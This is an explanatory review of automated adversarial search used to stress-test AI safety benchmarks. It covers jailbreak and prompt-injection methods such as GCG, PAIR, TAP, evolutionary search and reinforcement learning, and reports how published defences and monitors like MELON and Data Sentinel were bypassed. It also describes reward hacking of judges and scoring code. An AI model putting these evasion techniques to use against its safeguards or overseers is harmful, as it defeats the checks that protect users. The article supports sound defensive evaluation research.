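# Automated adversarial search as a stress test for AI safety benchmarks

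## What is a safety benchmark, and why attack one?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system behaves when someone tries to misuse it or turn it against its user. It consists of a fixed set of tasks, a way of running the system on them, and a scorer that turns the outcomes into a number, usually the share of attacks that succeeded. Developers report these numbers when they release a model, and researchers do so when they propose a defence, which is anything added to make a model resist attack, such as extra training, a standing instruction or a filter.

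Adversarial search uses a program to look for inputs that make a system behave less safely than its benchmark score suggests. The program tries an input, observes the system's response, and uses that response to choose a better input. The inputs it finds show how much of a good score came from the system and how much from the weakness of the original test.

### The parts of a benchmark

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. It contains 510 harmful "behaviours", each describing something a public chatbot should not do, in areas ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation. Some come with a passage of context or an image.

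A test runs in three steps. An attack method takes a behaviour and writes a number of prompts intended to elicit it. The model under test answers each prompt. A judge, which is a second model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, then marks each answer 1 or 0. (For copyrighted text a matching program does this job.) The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of the marks:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

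Here $y$ is the behaviour, $g$ is the attack method, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts $g$ generated, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer cut off after $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge.

The formula is simple, but most of its symbols involve a choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the answer length $T$ alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the scorers of earlier papers. Those papers had no standard length, but HarmBench fixes it at 512. The judge $c$ needs a rule for partial successes. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, say, the malicious code has bugs, so that an incompetent model isn't mistaken for a safe one. The model $f$ includes the details of how it is run. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under several reasonable configurations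 and got success rates between 71% and 85%. The rate was 47% without the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a mailbox or a bank account. It tests them for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, divert it from its user's task. The attacker is a third party, not the user. The benchmark has four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking), with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals. In the banking setting, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a file the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The benchmark has grown since,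 and *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts 949 pairs.

The benchmark scores these cases with its own code, not a judge model. The code inspects the simulated world afterwards and checks whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judge model that reads the same text.

AgentDojo reports ASR alongside utility, meaning how well the agent does its legitimate work, measured both with and without attacks. An agent that refused to do anything would score well on ASR alone. In the original experiments, one defence, a classifier that scans tool outputs for injections, cut the ASR on GPT-4o to about 8% but raised so many false alarms that the agent lost much of its utility.

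An ASR also needs a denominator. It can be a share of attempts or a share of attacked tasks, and the two can differ when an attacker may retry. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated each of five injection attacks 25 times and reported that average success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). Such differences are part of why a rate published in one study may not carry over to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which assembles its test from published attacks, could not always reproduce the rates in the original papers and points to differences in success thresholds, models and settings.

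### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black boxes that reveal the probabilities behind an answer from those that return only the answer. The probabilities give the attacker much more information to guide a search, because they show progress even when an attempt fails, such as a rise in the probability of compliance from 1% to 5%.

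Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack was fixed before the defence under test was known, while an adaptive attack is designed by a person, or optimised by a program, against that particular defence. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to keep adding adaptive attacks to AgentDojo. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoDojo* that most people who propose a defence test it on the hand-written injections that come with the benchmark.

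Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than a benchmark's stock attacks. When CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) then developed new attacks for that model using some of the user tasks. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks, which had not been used to develop the attacks.

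### Three things a search can defeat

A search that raises the attack success rate (ASR) may have beaten the defended model. However, the search receives only a score, and there are two other ways to get the same score.

A search that is rewarded whenever the judge labels an output "harmful" will settle on outputs that get that label, whether or not a person would agree. Judges vary greatly in reliability. In a human audit reported in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), only 14% of the answers that one judge had counted as jailbreaks of a small model were actually harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's judge. To limit this problem, Mazeika and colleagues forbid optimising against the judge that computes the final score, and supply a second judge, trained from a different base model, for use during the search. But the two judges share many errors. On a set of answers labelled by people, the second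 judge made 51 errors, and the final judge made 26 of the same ones, so an attack that exploits an error in the second judge has a fair chance of exploiting the final judge too.

The remaining route is through flaws in the scoring code or the tasks. A program that checks whether an email was sent can have a bug, and a task can have a loophole that its designer never noticed. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed various bugs in its scenarios. They also dropped some low-quality tasks from their version, *agentdojo inspect*. Such flaws allow reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

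An attack can succeed by exposing a weakness in the model or a flaw in the benchmark, such as a judge that can be fooled or a faulty checker. The attack success rate (ASR) counts both as successes, so somebody has to look at the successful cases to tell them apart. Nasr and colleagues did so by hand for all of their attacks.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Suppose a company builds a filter and tests it on all 100 published attack strings. The filter blocks all of them, and the company reports an ASR of 0%. But the filter only checks whether an input matches one of those 100 strings, which it keeps in a stored list. If an attacker changes a few words in one of them, the new string doesn't match and the attack succeeds.

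If the claim was that the filter stops this kind of attack, the reworded string refutes it, despite the filter's 100 earlier successes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way around a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

For one successful attack to refute a safety claim, the success has to be valid, meaning that the scorer was right to count it and the attack stayed within the rules. Jailbreak searches sometimes break the rules by accident. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack code, including HarmBench's, often fails to exclude control tokens that no user could type into a chat. The claim also has to be one that a single case can refute. One success doesn't refute the claim that at most 5% of attempts succeed. To refute that, the attacker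 has to show a higher success rate, measured on held-out data as CAISI's was.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, for two reasons. The first is sampling error. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no added defence resisted AgentDojo's stock attack in all 20 of the banking cases tried, but zero successes in 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. More trials would reduce that uncertainty. *Bounded Agents* describes a far larger exercise, an arena run by the security company Gray Swan with 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 frontier models gave way at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

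More trials of the same kind would not close the second gap. Zero failures in 100 trials would ordinarily put the invented filter's failure rate below about 3%, but only for strings drawn from the same pool, and the attacker has no reason to draw from that pool. The company needed trials that adapt to the filter. The stronger the search, the more a failed attack supports a claim of robustness. A search's strength depends on its access, methods and budget (the computation, queries or attempts it may use).

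Real defences can behave much like the invented one. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. It blocked all the static attacks, but a modest black-box search, which learned only whether each injection had worked, reached an ASR of 28%. Five defences had held the static attacks near zero on that agent, and the search raised the ASR against four of them. It made no progress against the fifth, Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make. Because the same search succeeded against the other four, its failure here is some evidence that Progent is robust, though a stronger search might still succeed.

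### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this on image classifiers, years before anyone attacked chatbots. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. The change is often no more than about 3% of the brightness range at any pixel. Defences soon appeared, but new attacks quickly broke them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting such images.

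The next year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The standard attack climbs the gradient, moving the pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. These seven defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, by accident or by design, so the attack stalled although adversarial images were there to find. The repairs were often simple. Some defences first passed the image $x$ through a cleaning step $g$ that has no usable derivative. Since cleaning barely alters the image, $g(x)\approx x$, an attacker can run the classifier $f$ on the cleaned image as usual and, when computing the gradient, pretend that the cleaning step is not there:

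$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This and two related techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences, which did not obfuscate gradients, both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of them still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack.

Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from top conferences and circumvented all of them using only known tools. Many of the original evaluations had been adaptive only in name. They often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need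 tuning for each defence.

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a partial answer with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two use gradient ascent and set their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one of 49 models with published robustness figures, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

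A single failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. In one row of those results, the first gradient attack left a defence's accuracy at 89%. The second, which follows the same procedure but maximises a different quantity, reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences rather than the strongest possible one, and it became the standard. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 defended models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Despite this standard test, no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

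No such minimum standard existed when researchers began defending language models, and much of their work went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in the image-classifier work, bypassed twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

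## How does a program search for attacks?

Most automated attacks on language models run the same loop. Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them by running them on the target, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next candidates. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the search budget runs out.

The methods differ mainly in how they generate candidate attacks. A program can calculate them from the target's gradients, or have an attacker model revise its last failed attempt. It can also mutate and recombine earlier attempts, or train an attacker model to write better attacks.

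### Why text is harder to search than images

An attack on an image classifier can change a pixel by a tiny amount, and the gradient reliably predicts the effect of such a change. Text doesn't allow tiny changes because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) noted that attacks on text models still lagged behind attacks on image models, which could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any vision task.

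One workaround is to treat tokens as if they could vary continuously, follow the gradient as one would with an image, and convert the result back into real tokens. The conversion often undoes the progress made by following the gradient. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used two methods of this kind to try to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output 100 harmful strings word for word, and neither method produced any of them.

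Gradients are also misleading because they describe the effect of small changes to the current text, and replacing one word with another is a large change. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

Scoring also takes a lot of computation. An attacker can test an image by running a classifier once, but testing a jailbreak requires the target to write an answer and a judge to grade it. Testing an injection in AgentDojo requires an agent to work through a whole task.

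### Gradient search

A jailbreak either works or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome has no gradient. Gradient methods therefore optimise a substitute, which is the probability that the target begins its answer with a chosen opening, usually a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has started to comply tends to carry on. In notation close to that of *Claudini* (2026), the token-forcing loss is

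$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(t_i \mid C(x) \oplus t_{<i}\big)$$

The suffix $x$ is a short run of tokens that the attacker adds to the request and can change freely. $C(x)$ is everything the model reads: the system message, the request and the suffix. The tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ make up the chosen opening, $t_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$-th, and $\oplus$ appends them to the context. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $p_\theta$ to the next token. The sum is the log probability of the whole opening, so the loss approaches zero as the opening becomes certain.

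Zou and colleagues considered other targets. Forcing a complete harmful answer would limit the search to one of many possible wordings. The first word alone is too easy a target, because a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless can also make the response begin with an affirmative word.

Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), lowers the loss by replacing one token at a time. Suppose the suffix has three tokens, the vocabulary has ten, and the opening has two. With the current suffix, the model gives the first token of the opening a probability of 0.02. Once that token is in place, it gives the second a probability of 0.5. The whole opening then has a probability of $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$.

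Each of the three positions could take any of nine other tokens, which makes 27 possible swaps. A single gradient calculation estimates how each swap would change the loss. GCG shortlists the $k$ most promising replacements at every position, so $k=2$ gives six swaps. It then picks a random batch of four from the shortlist and runs the model on each to find the true loss.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True loss after the swap |
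|---|---|---|
| Position 1, token D | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Position 1, token H | −0.9 | 4.3 |
| Position 2, token B | −1.2 | 3.5 |
| Position 3, token F | −0.6 | 4.4 |

GCG makes the swap with the lowest true loss, which puts token B at position 2. The opening's probability rises to about 0.03, and GCG computes a new gradient for the next step. Token D had the best estimate but would have raised the loss. GCG can tolerate such errors because it uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the gradient calculation with a learned prediction of the gradient, which doesn't need to be exact.

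In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, $k$ was 256, and each run evaluated 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. Each step still tested less than 0.1% of the possible single-token swaps, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 such swaps in a 20-token suffix.

Small design choices matter a lot in such a large search space. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance and tests the whole batch of candidates there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B to produce 25% of the exact target strings, while GCG got it to produce 88%.

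GCG needs white-box access and gives precise control over a model's output. Its suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. An attacker can also use it against a closed model by optimising one suffix against several open models and many requests at once, then sending the result to the closed one. Zou and colleagues tried a handful of such suffixes on each request, and at least one worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. These models date from 2023, but one finding applies more widely. Success on the closed models peaked partway through the search and then declined, even as the loss on the open models kept falling, because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of the open models.

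The loss is also a poor guide for prompt injection. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email needs a particular tool call with the right address. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that making the agent more likely to agree doesn't make it more likely to produce that call.

### Refinement by an attacker model

A program can also use a language model to write better prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score, along with all its earlier attempts, and writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives only the new prompt.

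This feedback contains far more information than a number. A refusal often includes a reason, which the attacker model can respond to. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so it uses at most 90 queries. Against Vicuna-13B it succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful behaviours, with an average of 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with its usual 256,000. The difference in computation is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because a GCG evaluation only computes a loss, while a PAIR query makes the target write up to 150 tokens. PAIR was also weak against the better-defended models of the time, succeeding on 4% of behaviours with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.

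*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method known as TAP, in which the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards the unpromising variations before they reach the target. After the target has answered the rest, only the highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next round. On GPT-4, this raised the success rate from PAIR's 60% to 90% and reduced the average number of queries from 38 to 29.

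Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo with branching and pruning removed one at a time. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 points of the full method's rate, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

Both methods need only black-box access and produce readable prompts, so they suit closed models and small budgets. Their drawback is that the attacker model never changes, so information gained about the target on one behaviour does not carry over to the next.

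### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and builds new ones from the best. Older attacks on text altered it mechanically, for instance by swapping in synonyms. Newer ones have a language model write the mutations, which keeps the text coherent and allows larger changes. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used for prompt injection, a controller program picks several earlier attempts from the pool, some strong and some random. A mutator model reads them with their scores and the target's responses, then writes eight new candidates. The program runs these on the target, scores them and updates the pool.

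Selection only works if some failed attempts score higher than others. If the score records only success or failure, the search becomes random guessing. Nasr and colleagues found that the target's log-probabilities did not help with this, so they had a separate critic model read each outcome and rate the attempt from 1 to 10.

If a search selects candidates only by score, its pool can fill with near-copies of the current leader. The MAP-Elites algorithm avoids this with a grid, or archive, in which each cell holds the best candidate of one kind. A new candidate competes only with the one in its own cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this method to adversarial prompts. As *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes it, a mutator model changes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge model assesses the answer. Nasr and colleagues used a grid that sorted attempts by length and diversity. It did better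 than a plain pool in a few settings, though they doubt that the exact choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

Evolutionary search, like PAIR and TAP, needs only black-box access, as long as the attacker can see what the target did. It works well against agents, where success means getting the agent to take a specific action, which a gradient computed on the agent's opening words would not measure. On a selection of AgentDojo cases with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's stock attack succeeded 30% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded in every case, with a median of 13 queries.

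### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so that successes on one attempt improve the next. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker model writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and each receives a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then compares each attack with the group:

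$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in successful attacks more probable and those in failed attacks less probable. It limits how far one round of training can move these probabilities, and it penalizes the attacker for drifting too far from the original model.

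If all 16 attacks in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is a serious problem at the start, when nearly every attack fails. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), only 39% of groups provided any training signal early in training, compared with 89% by the end.

Chen and colleagues get a training signal from failed attacks by comparing them with each other. A feedback model reads each new injection next to the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. That probability becomes part of the reward, so a failed injection earns a higher reward if it is judged more promising. With a small attacker model of 1.5 billion parameters and at most 260 queries per case, the method hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 24% for the best of the benchmark's templates.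 However, the extra signal is the feedback model's opinion and doesn't measure how close the target came to being hijacked.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) use a simpler reward scale. An output with no readable attack earns little, a well-formed attack that fails earns slightly more, and a successful attack earns much more. They trained an attacker on one set of goals, and it also became better at attacking goals it had not seen. The main attraction of reinforcement learning is that training produces a reusable attacker.

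Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model that also refines its attacks. In each session, the model has five rounds to revise its attack using the target's response and the score, and the best of the five scores counts. It runs 32 sessions for each case, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, updates it across sessions.

The attacker needs to train its own model, but how much access it needs to the target model depends on the reward. If the reward is based on whether an attack visibly succeeds, the attacker needs only the target model's outputs. Several of the rewards in Nasr and colleagues' experiments used the probability that the target model would produce the string the attacker wanted, so the attacker needed access to the model's probabilities.

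### From prompts to programs

GCG and PAIR each use a fixed procedure to search for a single prompt. A search can also change the procedure itself. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits a Python program that generates jailbreaks. The program decides which techniques to use, how to combine them and which target to send each prompt to. A fixed test then runs the program against the targets for five minutes, and three judge models from different developers vote on each answer. The agent keeps the edit if the overall score improves on the last one and otherwise reverts it. It also reads a breakdown of what worked where and writes down hypotheses for later cycles.

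Gautam and colleagues tested whether writing code makes a difference by running the search against GPT-4.1 with three levels of freedom. When the agent could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, the success rate averaged 46% over the last 13 of 30 cycles. When it could also add new techniques written as text templates, the average was 64%. When it could rewrite anything in the program, the average was 79%. In that version, the agent wrote functions that combined existing techniques and chose techniques according to the category of harm, which the other two versions could not do.

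The comparison covers only one target, and the judges that guided the search also computed the final rates, a practice that HarmBench's rules forbid. In a set of answers labelled by people, about 91% of those that the three judges together marked as harmful were harmful. A search that optimises against the judges could lower that figure.

A search over programs produces a reusable program, but each evaluation requires running a whole batch of attacks instead of one. Even so, Gautam and colleagues spent only $116 and about 15 hours producing two benchmarks of 200 prompts each. *Claudini* searches one level higher, using agents to rewrite optimisation algorithms such as GCG.

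### Why searches need constraints on variety

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but many stress tests need more. They may aim to find out which kinds of harm a model permits, or to collect attacks for training a defence. Finding many versions of the same attack helps little with either aim.

A search rewarded only for success tends to produce attacks that are more successful but less varied. Tava trained an attacker model and a defending model against each other, and measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of the meaning of attacks on the same behaviour. After 24 updates, the attacker retained between 61% and 63% of its original variety across three runs, while its first-attempt success rate against the original, untrained defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points.

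The attacker's reward is a likelier cause of this narrowing than the defender, which learns to block some attacks and so leaves fewer that work. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the defender, and the attacker lost variety sooner. After 12 updates, it retained 50% of its variety against the frozen defender and 89% against one that kept learning. Successful attacks also resembled each other more than attacks in general did, and new attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. Training on success therefore pulls the attacker towards what has already worked. Tava ran each condition only once and didn't test a different reward, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

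Designers counteract the narrowing in several ways. The grid in MAP-Elites reserves room for unlike candidates. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead require the final set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ to pass a minimum for diversity and another for coverage, which they define as

$$\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{I}\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal{A}} V_j(p) > \tau_j\Big)$$

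Here $k$ is the number of threat categories, $V_j(p)$ is how strongly prompt $p$ exposes a weakness in category $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the level that counts as a finding. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if at least one prompt exceeds that level and 0 otherwise. A set needs both minimums, because a hundred differently worded attacks that all expose the same one of six categories would be diverse but have a coverage of only one sixth. When Wei and colleagues removed the constraints, the search converged on a few templates without the diversity minimum and missed whole categories without the coverage minimum.

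AutoRISE scores programs on the variety of their attacks as well as their success. Success counts for 60% of the score, and four other measures count for 10% each: how much the prompts differ from one another, how much they differ from those in recent cycles, how many harm categories they breach, and how many targets they breach. A score like this can rise even when the attack success rate falls. For example, if a program's success rate drops by 10 points but it goes from breaching two of the eight harm categories to breaching all of them, it loses 0.06 and gains 0.075.

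## How far do published defence results fall under a stronger attack?

Most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection fail most of the time under a strong search, including some whose own tests had put the attack success rate (ASR) near zero. The defences that hold up best restrict what an agent can do or what text can leave the system, but many of them cover only a narrow task or make the agent less useful.

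### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences of four kinds. Three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate classifier to filter out attacks. The last two depend on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used evolutionary search on the eight defences tested on AgentDojo and reinforcement learning on the other four, and they also tried gradient search on one of those four. They assumed that the attacker has a lot of computing power and may know how the defence works. Gradient search had white-box access to the model, and some of the reinforcement learning used the model's probabilities. Evolutionary search used only the model's outputs, plus the classifier's confidence score when the defence was a filter.

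Manual checks guarded against false successes. In one such case, involving a defence called StruQ, the attacker learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. Models do that anyway, so the high score was not evidence about StruQ.

The table shows results on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. The static ASR comes from the benchmark's stock attack. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model retrained from Llama 3.3 70B. The median covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

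| Defence | Kind | Static ASR | ASR under search | Median queries | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
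| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The developers of Meta SecAlign had reported an even lower static rate of 2%.

The other four defences did no better. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% against RPO, an optimised standing instruction, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. Gradient search reached 96% against RPO. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The test of Data Sentinel measured accuracy instead of ASR. The attacker had to switch a model's task from judging a text's sentiment to detecting spam, or the reverse. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

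Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across defences, because the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71%, for example, come from different tasks and searches. Comparisons within the table are safer, but each search ran only once per case, and results vary a lot between runs.

A low static ASR can also come from the model instead of the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every stock attack with no defence, so a useless defence tested on it would have scored 0%. Evolutionary search hijacked the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Spotlighting had a static ASR of 1% when combined with Meta SecAlign, but Meta SecAlign alone scored 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate by two percentage points.

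The defences did best against the search on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would overcome this resistance too, but they didn't test that.

### Why each kind of defence failed

The prompt defences tell the model to focus on the user's task. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's task. Focusing the model on the user's task doesn't block these injections, because the attacker's step appears to be part of that task. RPO failed instead because its developers had optimised its instruction against a set of existing attacks, and the instruction didn't generalise to new ones.

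The training defences also generalised poorly. Their developers trained the models on attacks generated from templates and simple optimisation, and the models learned to resist similar attacks. Most of the attacks that succeeded against them imitated system-level instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of adversarial images also failed. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated against them throughout training.

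The filters are mostly small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Out of context, a successful injection often looked like a routine office note. A stricter filter would catch more of these injections but also block more legitimate notes. PIGuard and Protect AI already cut the agent's utility from 74% to 39%.

The two secret-based defences look for signs that an injection has taken control. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the key doesn't appear. The search found text that redefined the model's task without stopping the detector from repeating the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, they probably came from an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent,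 a search given no information about MELON still reached an ASR of 76%, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. When the attacker model was given a description of MELON, it wrote injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the ASR rose to 95%.

### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

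This comparison favours the human participants, because many people tried each scenario and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a committed individual. But it missed nearly a third of the scenarios that the participants broke as a group, so a defence that survives one run of it could still fall to people.

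The contest gave mixed evidence on whether the defences slowed people down. In the one scenario that tested MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded was lower with the defence on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, it fell from 11% to 0.4%. In the one scenario that tested Spotlighting, 29% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the defence and 44% with it. People put different amounts of effort into different challenges, so neither comparison measures a defence's effect precisely.

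### Cheaper searches on more defences

Few developers have the resources for these attacks, so it matters whether a modest search also exposes weak defences. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models with AutoDojo, which gives an attacker model six chances to rewrite an injection. The attacker model receives only the number of times each version worked, and each injection has to work across several user requests.

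The search broke through PIGuard. It also raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 13% to 33% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to delete injections, and from 7% to 15% against Protect AI.

Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better. The ASR for DRIFT, which checks tool calls against a plan made in advance, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and checks where the data in each tool call came from. Its ASR stayed at 0%, but utility fell from 67% to 26%. ROPE, which also tracks where data came from, kept utility at 60% with an ASR of 4.4%. ROPE is Ma and colleagues' own defence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

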